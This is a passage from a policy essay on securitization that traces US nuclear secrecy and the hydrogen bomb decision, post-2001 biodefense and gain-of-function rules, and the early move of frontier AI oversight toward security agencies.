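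Civilians generated some of the military demand themselves. The report by the commission's General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, is famous for opposing the hydrogen bomb, but it opens with the complaint that production of fissionable material might be too low and asks for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. Civilian control did very little to limit the US stockpile, which grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, according to figures the government has since declassified.

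The military also eventually gained custody of the weapons, as Groves had wanted. Truman's administration feared that officers might use them prematurely, so the commission kept almost the whole stockpile. From Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces held nearly every weapon, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. This change did not require reopening the 1946 debate, because the Act already let the president order the commission to hand weapons over. It resembles the slow shift through routine that the Paris School describes, although the security label probably explains only part of it. Soviet forces could strike at short notice, which gave the United States a reason to keep bomber crews on alert, and those crews could not collect their bombs from a civilian depot.

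### Secret from the start

Congress kept much more of the wartime system when it came to information. It created a legal category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish. Under ordinary classification, by contrast, information is open until an official classifies it. According to a Physics World review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the law could be read to mean that restricted data is "born secret", no matter who comes up with it or where.

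On that reading, a physicist who had never worked for the government could create a secret by solving a problem at home. A physicist who passed it on with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation could face up to ten years in prison. If the physicist intended to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death.

D'Agostino (2021), introducing an interview with Wellerstein, says the category rests on the idea that the bomb poses such a unique threat to humanity that its secrets need a special legal construction. This is very close to the Copenhagen School's definition of securitization, but differs in that Congress wrote the exception into permanent law after open debate. Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) describes secrecy on this scale as foreign to both American science and democracy.

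Some overlap between civilian and military secrets was unavoidable, because a reactor that generates power also makes plutonium. However, Congress had a more open version of the law before it. McMahon's draft of December 1945 promised the free dissemination of basic scientific information, but that section had disappeared by August 1946, according to a history from the Y-12 uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. The political mood had changed in between, especially after news broke in February that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information. Rivalry and fear of espionage explain the section's removal better than the physics does, since the physics had not changed.

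Courts have never fully tested the idea that information can be born secret. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the journalist Howard Morland, had no security clearance or access to restricted data. A judge blocked publication for several months, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether something Morland could discover this way had really been a secret.

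### The failure of international control

Congress had meant at least part of this secrecy to be temporary. The 1946 Act barred the exchange of information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries only until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. American diplomats were trying to negotiate such safeguards that summer.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 was named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, but most of its ideas came from Oppenheimer. Its central proposal, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, was an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The authority would own the materials and plants outright, so it would depend much less on inspection. Inspectors of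 national plants would have had to judge whether each was being used for peace or war, which is difficult when the same plant can do both. Under the proposal, no nation could own such a plant, so finding a nationally owned one would prove a violation.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the authority but demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union. Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and give up nuclear weapons before discussing how to check compliance. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

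Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Baruch's would have let the United States keep its bombs until controls were in place, while the Soviet Union opened its territory. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. The Soviet Union abstained when Baruch's plan came to a vote on December 31, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

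Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world, and their distrust of each other had grown since early 1945. Some American support for the plan was cynical, and by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had. American officials never considered concessions on the main proposal, partly because they thought Soviet troops threatened Europe while the American army was going home. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet Union was meanwhile building its own bomb as fast as it could.

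Baruch's penalties made agreement harder, but it is difficult to think of a wording that Joseph Stalin would have accepted. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, however, that historians know far less about the Soviet side. The plan was put forward on behalf of humanity and was the official policy of the only country with the bomb. Rivalry between nations still defeated it, as one would expect from Sears's thesis. The security framing may have hardened both sides' positions, but the rivalry is enough to explain the plan's failure.

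### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test. Some scientists and officials wanted to answer it with a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger reaction in a form of hydrogen. Adding more of this cheap fuel would make the explosion bigger, and the only limit was how much a plane or ship could carry.

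*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes the fierce and largely secret debate that followed. The participants included a few dozen leading scientists, the five atomic energy commissioners, the State and Defense departments, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the program. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence and the commissioner Lewis Strauss campaigned for the bomb.

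Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met on October 29 and 30, and none would endorse a high-priority program to build the hydrogen bomb. They gave it a better than even chance of working within five years, but said that using it would kill civilians on a far greater scale than the atomic bomb. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building it. They argued that if the Soviet Union ever used one, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be a comparable reply. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that all nations renounce it together. The whole committee asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement.

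The commissioners then split three to two. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, a memorandum to Truman, Lilienthal (1949) and two others advised against building the weapon. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union in secret first, and to go ahead if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. All five thought that public discussion was necessary and desirable, and that it would release no secrets because the general principles were already well known, including to the Russians.

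This is unusually direct evidence about the purpose of secrecy. The only technical reason for it was to hide how the bomb might be ignited, which the advisory committee had already proposed leaving out of the public statement. That reason did not apply to the fact that the government was considering such a weapon. By the commissioners' own account, hiding that fact kept very little from the Soviet government and a great deal from Americans.

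The public learned of the H-bomb debate by accident. On November 1, Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, appeared in a television debate on whether atomic secrecy had gone too far. He thought it had not, and to show what scientists might give away, he revealed that they wanted a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) reports that hardly anyone noticed until The Washington Post put the story on its front page on November 18. Lilienthal met Truman that day and found him "mad as hops".

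Truman asked a committee of three for advice on the hydrogen bomb: Acheson, by now secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, and Lilienthal. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* reports that Acheson and Johnson voted to go ahead and Lilienthal voted against. That same day, January 31, 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work would continue on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

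A secret order accompanied the announcement and forbade any further official information about the bomb without Truman's approval. It also moved authority toward a security agency by giving the Defense Department an equal say over the scale and pace of the work. Until then the commission had normally consulted the department but taken full responsibility for new weapons itself. Foster later cited the department's new power in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* when, as acting secretary of defense, he pressed for a fresh look at the effort.

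The leak seems to have hurried the decision to pursue the bomb, which critics of secrecy might not expect. Truman told Lilienthal that there had been so much excited talk, in Congress and everywhere else, that he had no real alternative to going ahead. Wellerstein writes that Congress and the public strongly favored the bomb. But the public was debating without the best arguments against the weapon, because the advisory committee's report stayed classified until the 1970s, and nobody can know what people would have wanted if they had read it.

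Disagreement also became riskier inside the government. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him. That must have discouraged other advisers from dissenting, and they had no public platform to make the same case.

It is harder to tell whether the security framing also caused racing. Before the Soviet test, Oppenheimer and Conant had supported research on the hydrogen bomb despite some doubts. After the test, they opposed building the bomb even if the Soviet Union built one, while Lawrence and Teller wanted to speed up its development. People with the same information drew opposite conclusions, so the Soviet test alone did not make a faster program inevitable. The commissioners had warned Truman that going ahead would intensify the arms race "in a new way", but he overruled most of his expert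 advisers within five months of learning about the test.

American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet program, which was already under way. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading physicists, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advisory committee had been basically correct, since the United States could have waited and still caught up before a Soviet lead mattered. Both men may be right, in which case rivalry explains why both countries would eventually have had the weapon, while the United States hurried because of the belief that any delay endangered survival.

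### Dahl, Wills and Scarry

In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy. He developed the point in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), arguing that Americans had handed decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group without ever really choosing to. He called the underlying principle "guardianship", the old idea that only a qualified minority is fit to rule.

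The best argument for leaving decisions to guardians is that the issues are complex. In an essay drawn from the book, Dahl writes that guardians would need moral knowledge of the public good, technical knowledge of how to achieve it, and the will to pursue it. He objects that technical experts have no special claim to moral knowledge. How many civilians a country may threaten to kill, and how much risk it should run to deter an attack, are moral questions. Dahl suggested that citizens chosen by lot could study such questions and advise on them.

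The hydrogen bomb debate supports Dahl on the limits of expertise. The commissioner Henry Smyth, a physicist, told Truman that after eight years of thinking about these problems he was "keenly aware" of his lack of special competence. The debate gives less support to Dahl's hopes for the public, because the most cautious advice came from eight scientists meeting in private, while public opinion favored the bomb. Dahl could fairly reply that the public had never seen that advice.

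The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project, which President Franklin Roosevelt ran without the knowledge of most of Congress, became the model for the national security state. In his account, Americans came to treat the presidency as if the country were always at war because the president alone could order the use of the bomb. Later presidents used that status to justify secrecy, covert operations and wars that Congress never declared.

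In a 2010 review for the Carnegie Endowment, George Perkovich thinks the book blames the bomb for too much. He argues that the memory of Pearl Harbor and a global contest with a secretive enemy would probably have concentrated power in the presidency anyway. This is persuasive about the wider system, since the bomb isn't needed to explain the Central Intelligence Agency or the undeclared war in Korea. It is needed to explain restricted data, however, because no other American weapon received its own legal category of secrets.

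Wills also gives too little weight to Congress. The 1946 Act gave the Joint Committee 18 members from both parties and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". This oversight was strong on paper and often in practice, but it did not mean restraint. In the autumn of 1949, a subcommittee returned from the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos eager for an immediate hydrogen bomb program, and McMahon, who had championed civilian control, planned a closed session to push for it. Congress was pressing the president to do more.

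Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, saw the weapons themselves as the problem. *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) argues that the Constitution divides the power to make war between Congress, which must declare it, and a large number of citizens, who must agree to fight it. A nuclear weapon lets one person kill millions without the consent of either. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) calls such weapons "out of ratio" and essentially ungovernable. If Scarry is right, describing nuclear weapons in less alarming language would change nothing, and only getting rid of them would help.

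*Bomb Control*, a review of Scarry's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objects that Scarry overlooks decades of struggle inside and around the government, including arms control efforts that began with the Acheson-Lilienthal report. A missile from the Soviet Union would have arrived in about half an hour, too soon for Congress to debate a reply, but a decision to strike first could wait for a vote. The 1946 Act contains nothing about who may order the use of a nuclear weapon. Presidents acquired that power through practice, and Truman had wanted to keep it away from the generals.

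In a more recent paper, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren distinguishes the limits that nuclear weapons themselves place on democracy from those that come from beliefs about strategy. Van Buuren finds that secrecy and the extreme concentration of power in the executive are both avoidable, but concludes that no view of nuclear strategy makes these weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy.

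### What returned to ordinary politics

Fallout weakened the secrecy around the hydrogen bomb. *The Ivy MIKE leak* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts how the government tried to conceal the first full test, which exploded in November 1952 with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT. A second large explosion, on March 1, 1954, was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because its designers had misjudged how one ingredient would behave. It contaminated inhabited islands in the Pacific and gave the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* describes it as the public's first real look at the hydrogen bomb program. There is no clear evidence that haste caused the designers' mistake.

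The US government could classify bomb designs, but it could not stop scientists in other countries from measuring radioactive dust from its tests. From 1954 to 1963, scientists, mothers' groups and foreign governments campaigned against testing. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis also contributed, but public debate helped change a central part of nuclear weapons policy during the Cold War.

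The treaty did not ban underground tests, and the United States carried out several hundred more. Public interest faded after the fallout declined. This fits Hansen's warning about issues that drop out of public view.

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission released much of the technical information they needed to build them. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to take environmental damage seriously when it licensed power plants. By then many critics thought that an agency whose job was to promote nuclear power should not also decide whether it was safe. Congress agreed and abolished the commission in 1974. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which holds public hearings and whose decisions people can challenge in court. Promotion and the weapons laboratories went to a separate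 civilian agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The rules on restricted data still apply to the department's weapons work.

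## What happened when disease research was treated as a security matter

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. They came within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and Congress readily accepted that biological attack endangered the nation.

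The Army had built the atomic bomb in secret, but universities, hospitals and civilian health agencies were already in charge of disease research when it became a security matter, so these agencies had a lot of authority to lose. *Biodefense for the 21st Century*, a 2004 presidential directive, said that the old public health philosophy of prevention was "not sufficient" against enemies who use disease as a weapon.

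### Where the money went

Most of the new money went to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Department | Fiscal year 2001 | Fiscal year 2002 | 2001 to 2008 |
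|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 324 | 2,980 | 27,507 |
| Defense | 734 | 1,046 | 10,189 |
| Homeland Security and its forerunners | 40 | 85 | 6,450 |
| All departments | 1,327 | 4,970 | 48,330 |

The Defense Department received more than half of federal biodefense funding in fiscal year 2001, which ended that September. A year later, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) received 60 percent. The Defense Department's biodefense spending also rose by about 40 percent, so HHS's larger share did not come from cuts to the military's funding.

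HHS's large share partly reflects what counts as biodefense. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts civilian biodefense funding from 2001 to 2014 at $78.8 billion, of which HHS received $51.7 billion. But only $13.9 billion of the total went to programs aimed solely at deliberate attacks. The rest also served other purposes, such as preparing hospitals for disasters or studying how infections work. The Homeland Security and Defense departments had most of the budget for the attack-only programs, even without Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs that HHS and Homeland Security shared.

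Security funding therefore supported a good deal of ordinary public health, but it also changed what civilian scientists studied. The infectious disease institute funded at least 60 major biodefense initiatives from 2002 to 2004, along with eight research centers and eleven high-containment laboratories. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that NIH was favoring rare microbes with weapons potential over diseases that made far more people ill. NIH leaders disputed this. Other people's security concerns can set research priorities even when scientists keep control of the budget.

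These totals leave out classified work. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, a 2014 article by the political scientist Stefan Elbe, notes that any secret research by defense and security agencies would add to the roughly $79 billion.

HHS kept its lead, with 59 percent of the $11 billion requested for biodefense for 2023, compared with 15 percent for Defense and about 3 percent for Homeland Security, according to the White House budget office's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (OMB 2023). But treating disease as a security matter did not guarantee stable funding. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that funding for the wider field of health security would fall by almost $800 million in a single year. By December 2025 the Trump administration was cutting the CDC's workforce by a quarter, according to Feller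 (2025), in *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* HHS's preparedness office, ASPR (2026), projected that funding for vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures would fall $33.5 billion short of need over five years.

### Who makes the decisions

Congress had tightened control over dangerous microbes before the anthrax letters of 2001. In 1995 a white supremacist ordered plague bacteria by mail, and the next year Congress regulated shipments of what became known as select agents. It went much further after the anthrax attacks. A 2002 law required laboratories to register if they merely possessed a select agent, and it assigned the FBI to screen everyone with access. The USA PATRIOT Act barred several groups from access, including people with serious criminal records and most visiting scientists from countries the government lists as sponsors of terrorism.

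The CDC and the Agriculture Department still decide which microbes to regulate, and they register and inspect the laboratories. The FBI checks the people who would handle the microbes and advises on whether they pose a security risk. This gives the FBI real power, since a failed check can end a scientist's work on anthrax, but police are better equipped than doctors to make that judgment.

Congress divided authority over Project BioShield in a similar way. According to the Department of Homeland Security, the 2004 act has the secretary of homeland security determine which agents are a material threat to the population. The health secretary then judges the likely effect on public health and recommends countermeasures. Both secretaries must agree before they ask the president to release money. A health official who thinks influenza deserves the money more than anthrax cannot change the official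 list of threats. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* reports that later Congresses cancelled or transferred more than a third of the fund's original $5.6 billion, and that some of the transferred money paid for pandemic flu preparedness and basic research.

Authority then gradually moved back toward the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In 2006 Congress created an agency inside HHS to develop countermeasures. In January 2007 a presidential directive put HHS in charge of that work across the government, according to Inside Defense. Three years later Congress let officials move the remaining BioShield balance from Homeland Security's accounts to HHS.

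In 2018, President Trump replaced the 2004 directive with a memorandum that HHS published as *Support for National Biodefense* (2018). The memorandum made the health secretary chair of the committee that carries out biodefense strategy, with the secretaries of defense and homeland security as members. The national security adviser leads on policy, and disputes the committee cannot settle go to the National Security Council's process. Agencies do not have to tell the committee about intelligence activities or military plans.

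This history gives little support to the first claim, that authority moves to security agencies. Those agencies gained the power to define threats and vet people, and the White House security staff gained the final say in disputes, but health officials kept most of the money, the laboratories and the day-to-day decisions. One likely reason is that defending against disease requires vaccines, hospitals and doctors whether an outbreak is deliberate or natural, and the health department already had them. Hacking is different because the NSA had much of the relevant expertise before AI models could hack.

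### The H5N1 flu papers

Open science faced a hard test in late 2011 over research on the H5N1 strain of bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could. They altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu studies. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

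US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes the board as having up to 25 voting experts, in fields from microbiology and publishing to law enforcement and national security, and non-voting representatives of 15 federal agencies. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers only after removing details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought that the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds for dangerous mutations, and it also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the work.

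HHS passed the request to the journals. There was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after scientists had submitted them for publication. But this was only a request. The board had no legal power to stop either paper, and biology had no equivalent of the nuclear rules on restricted data.

The board's chair said the aim was not to withhold the information from people with a legitimate need for it, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Limiting access to those people was difficult because the ones who most needed to recognize the mutations were health workers in countries where H5N1 was circulating, and no system existed for giving thousands of them a secret version of a paper. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, attended mostly by flu specialists, favored publishing in full.

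In March the board met again to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both appeared within months. Before publishing, Fouchier had to obtain an export license from the Dutch government under ordinary trade law. No other authority could legally block either paper.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how scientists split openly over the first recommendation. The researchers and 37 colleagues defended their work but agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, a pause that eventually lasted a year. Many more people took part than in the hydrogen bomb debate, and they could argue about the actual experiments. Dissenters did not lose security clearances, since hardly anyone needed one.

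The alarm also prompted the government to act on the board's 2007 proposal for overseeing risky research. *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* recounts that the board waited more than four years for a reply. On March 29, 2012, the government issued a policy based on the proposal. The policy required a review of federally funded work that involved any of 15 microbes or toxins and seemed likely to produce any of seven effects, such as easier transmission. As in environmental debates, the main effect of warnings about survival was to put the issue on the political agenda.

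The case is limited evidence about deliberation. The public learned of the experiments because Fouchier had announced his results at a conference and university scientists need to publish. The 2012 policy covered only unclassified research, on the reasoning that classified projects already had information controls. Those controls may prevent leaks, but they do not let outsiders question whether a project is worth its risks.

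### From voluntary pauses to a ban

The rules that followed relied on reviewers inside the health department. Under a 2013 framework, NIH could fund work to make H5N1 more transmissible only if the proposal met seven conditions. The most important was that the resulting virus could plausibly arise in nature, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would never appear naturally, studying it offers little protection, and the main way it could start an outbreak is by escaping from the laboratory that made it.

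In 2014 staff at government laboratories shipped live anthrax that they believed was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October, after these blunders, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Agencies could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", so in principle they could cite security to loosen the restriction as well as to justify it. In 2017 a policy lifted the pause at HHS, after two international meetings, a contractor's risk study and a new report from the biosecurity board.

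This open process produced weak oversight. HHS reviewed only four proposals under the policy in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the last. Yet 63 of the 361 biosafety professionals who answered one survey question thought their institutions did this kind of research. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

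The covid pandemic made the subject much more political. NIH had helped fund coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, near where the outbreak began. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who led the infectious disease institute, shouted at each other in a Senate hearing over whether that work was "gain-of-function" research. Paul used the term for any experiment that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for the narrower set that needed special review. There is still no definitive evidence about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals.

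A stricter policy was due to start on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The office missed its deadline, which disappointed critics of the research as well. Reason (2025) quotes Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH and saw no practical reason for the delay.

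The replacement policy came out on July 28, 2026. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents it as addressing areas of research that pose "the greatest risk to our nation's security". The policy bans federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists some of them, including undermining vaccines, increasing transmission and recreating an extinct agent. The 2012 policy had a list of 15 microbes and toxins, while the new one can apply to any pathogen. It also restricts work with partners in certain foreign countries.

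Civilians are still in charge of the policy. The White House science office wrote it, the funding agencies apply it, and an independent body with a public role will review doubtful projects, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Securitization seems to have affected how severe the rules are more than which agencies are responsible for them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

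The measures match the danger only roughly. Huxiu's *Why the New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 will remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy's vague wording could make it either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The ban does not cover privately funded work, even though a virus made with private money would be just as dangerous. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that officials will look into rules for such work.

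### When defense looks like offense

Biodefense complicates arms control because it can look like an offensive weapons program. A government that wants to test a vaccine or a detector against a new weapon may have to make some of the weapon first, and foreign observers would see scientists producing a dangerous microbe in a secret laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows work on dangerous microbes for protective purposes but has no inspectors to check the purpose.

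On September 4, 2001, two weeks before the first anthrax letters, The New York Times revealed three secret US projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It ran the factory with harmless bacteria. The Pentagon also planned to make a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly engineered to defeat vaccines. Officials said all three projects were defensive and legal. The Biological Weapons Convention bans delivery devices designed for hostile use, and critics doubted that it allows a country to build a germ bomblet for any reason.

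That July the United States had rejected a draft protocol to the convention that would have introduced declarations and site visits. US negotiators argued that the visits would not catch cheats but would expose biodefense secrets and companies' confidential information. The first objection had some merit, because a fermenter used to make vaccine can be making a weapon a week later. But the draft would also have required countries to declare some of their biodefense work, and the US government knew when it rejected the draft that some of its own projects would be hard to explain.

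The political scientist Christian Enemark calls such problems "biosecurity dilemmas" in his 2017 book of that name. One of them is whether to "protect or proliferate", because research intended to protect people from a disease can also spread the knowledge and materials for using it as a weapon. This resembles the security dilemma but is worse, because a country can often count and locate a rival's tanks, while a defensive laboratory may differ from an offensive one only in what its managers intend.

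It is hard to show that US biodefense made other countries race. The Soviet Union had the best-known biological weapons program, and secretly expanded it after the United States had renounced such weapons in 1969 and both countries had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, but Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons regardless. Russia's later behavior is just as hard to interpret, because ambiguous defensive work can both frighten a rival and give it material for propaganda. In 2022 Russia accused US-backed laboratories in Ukraine of developing biological weapons, and United Nations officials said that they knew of no such program.

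A larger biodefense program also gives more people access to dangerous microbes. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had mailed the anthrax letters. It had first pursued another scientist, who later received a settlement worth $5.8 million. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The government closed the case in 2010, citing the genetic resemblance between the spores in the letters and those in a flask in his care, his unexplained late nights in the laboratory and his behavior.

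A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Government auditors criticized the FBI's genetic and statistical methods in 2014. Some of Ivins's colleagues thought he could not have made the powder with the equipment he had, and Senator Patrick Leahy, to whom one of the letters was addressed, did not believe the attacker had acted alone. The circumstantial case against Ivins is still substantial. If the FBI was right, a biodefense researcher carried out the attack that justified a huge expansion of the field.

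Policy has mostly focused on outsiders. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* observes that debates on synthetic biology dwell on possible misuse by amateurs and neglect insiders and military laboratories. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's research agency had become one of the largest US federal funders of the field.

### Elbe on HIV/AIDS, and Indonesia's flu samples

The security label may still be worth using if it saves lives. In January 2000 the United Nations Security Council debated HIV/AIDS, the first time it had discussed a disease as a threat to peace and security. In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), Elbe treats the question as a real dilemma. The argument in favor is that security language attracts attention and money for an epidemic that governments had neglected. Against this, Elbe sets several dangers:

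- Military and intelligence organizations, once involved, may override the civil liberties of people with HIV.
- Governments may help other countries only as far as their own interests require.
- States may give treatment first to soldiers and elites, whom they consider essential to security.
- Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat may undo efforts to make living with HIV seem normal.

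Elbe concludes that securitization theory cannot determine which side should win, but that people who know the dangers of security arguments can use those arguments in ways that reduce the dangers.

*The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS* (2006) credits security arguments with raising political commitment and funding. It also describes countries that classified infection rates in their armed forces, which made it harder to run prevention programs for soldiers and the civilians around them. However, the largest US program, which President George W. Bush announced in 2003 with a budget of $15 billion over five years, was run by civilians, and Bush presented it as "a work of mercy". Much of the funding that people attribute to fear may therefore have been given out of compassion. Rushton doubts that anyone had successfully securitized HIV/AIDS at the United Nations, because its agencies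 never discussed the disease mainly as a security issue.

If Rushton is right, the benefits and harms that Elbe describes come partly from securitizing moves that only some audiences accepted. A health minister could use the security argument to win over a finance ministry without handing the program to the army. In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark consider reserving the security label only for fast-spreading diseases, because emergency measures can suspend ordinary rights. But that would exclude HIV/AIDS, which has killed tens of millions of people over decades.

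Security measures also depend on the cooperation of countries with different priorities. In early 2007 Indonesia, which then had the most human deaths from H5N1, announced that it had stopped sending virus samples to WHO's laboratory network. Health officials elsewhere needed the samples to track mutations and prepare vaccines. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that companies used the samples to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. She later said that the United States might turn the samples into weapons, and pointed out that some genetic data had gone to the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

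There was no good evidence for the weapons charge, and the complaint about vaccines would have existed without it. But rich countries had spent years describing flu as a threat to their security while buying up vaccine for themselves, which made it easier for Supari to treat a virus as a national asset. Monitoring suffered during the dispute. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on new terms under which countries would share samples of potential pandemic flu viruses, and manufacturers using the network would contribute money and promise some vaccines, drugs or other help in return.

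## How authority over frontier models moved toward US security agencies

When US officials began to treat frontier AI as a security matter, civilians were in charge of it, as they had been of disease research. Private companies built the models, and the federal unit that tested some of them was part of the Commerce Department. By late 2026, the director of the NSA made the final decision on which models counted as dangerously good at hacking, and the director of national intelligence chaired the president's task force on AI. Both roles carry less legal power than they might seem to.

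### The civilian baseline

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a very large model, initially defined as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Commerce could change this threshold after consulting other departments, including Defense. Companies also had to report how they protected the model from theft and the results of their own safety tests, but the order did not let anyone stop a release.

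A civilian department received the reports, but Biden made them compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. National defense was therefore a legal basis for AI policy almost three years before the defense agencies gained their larger role.

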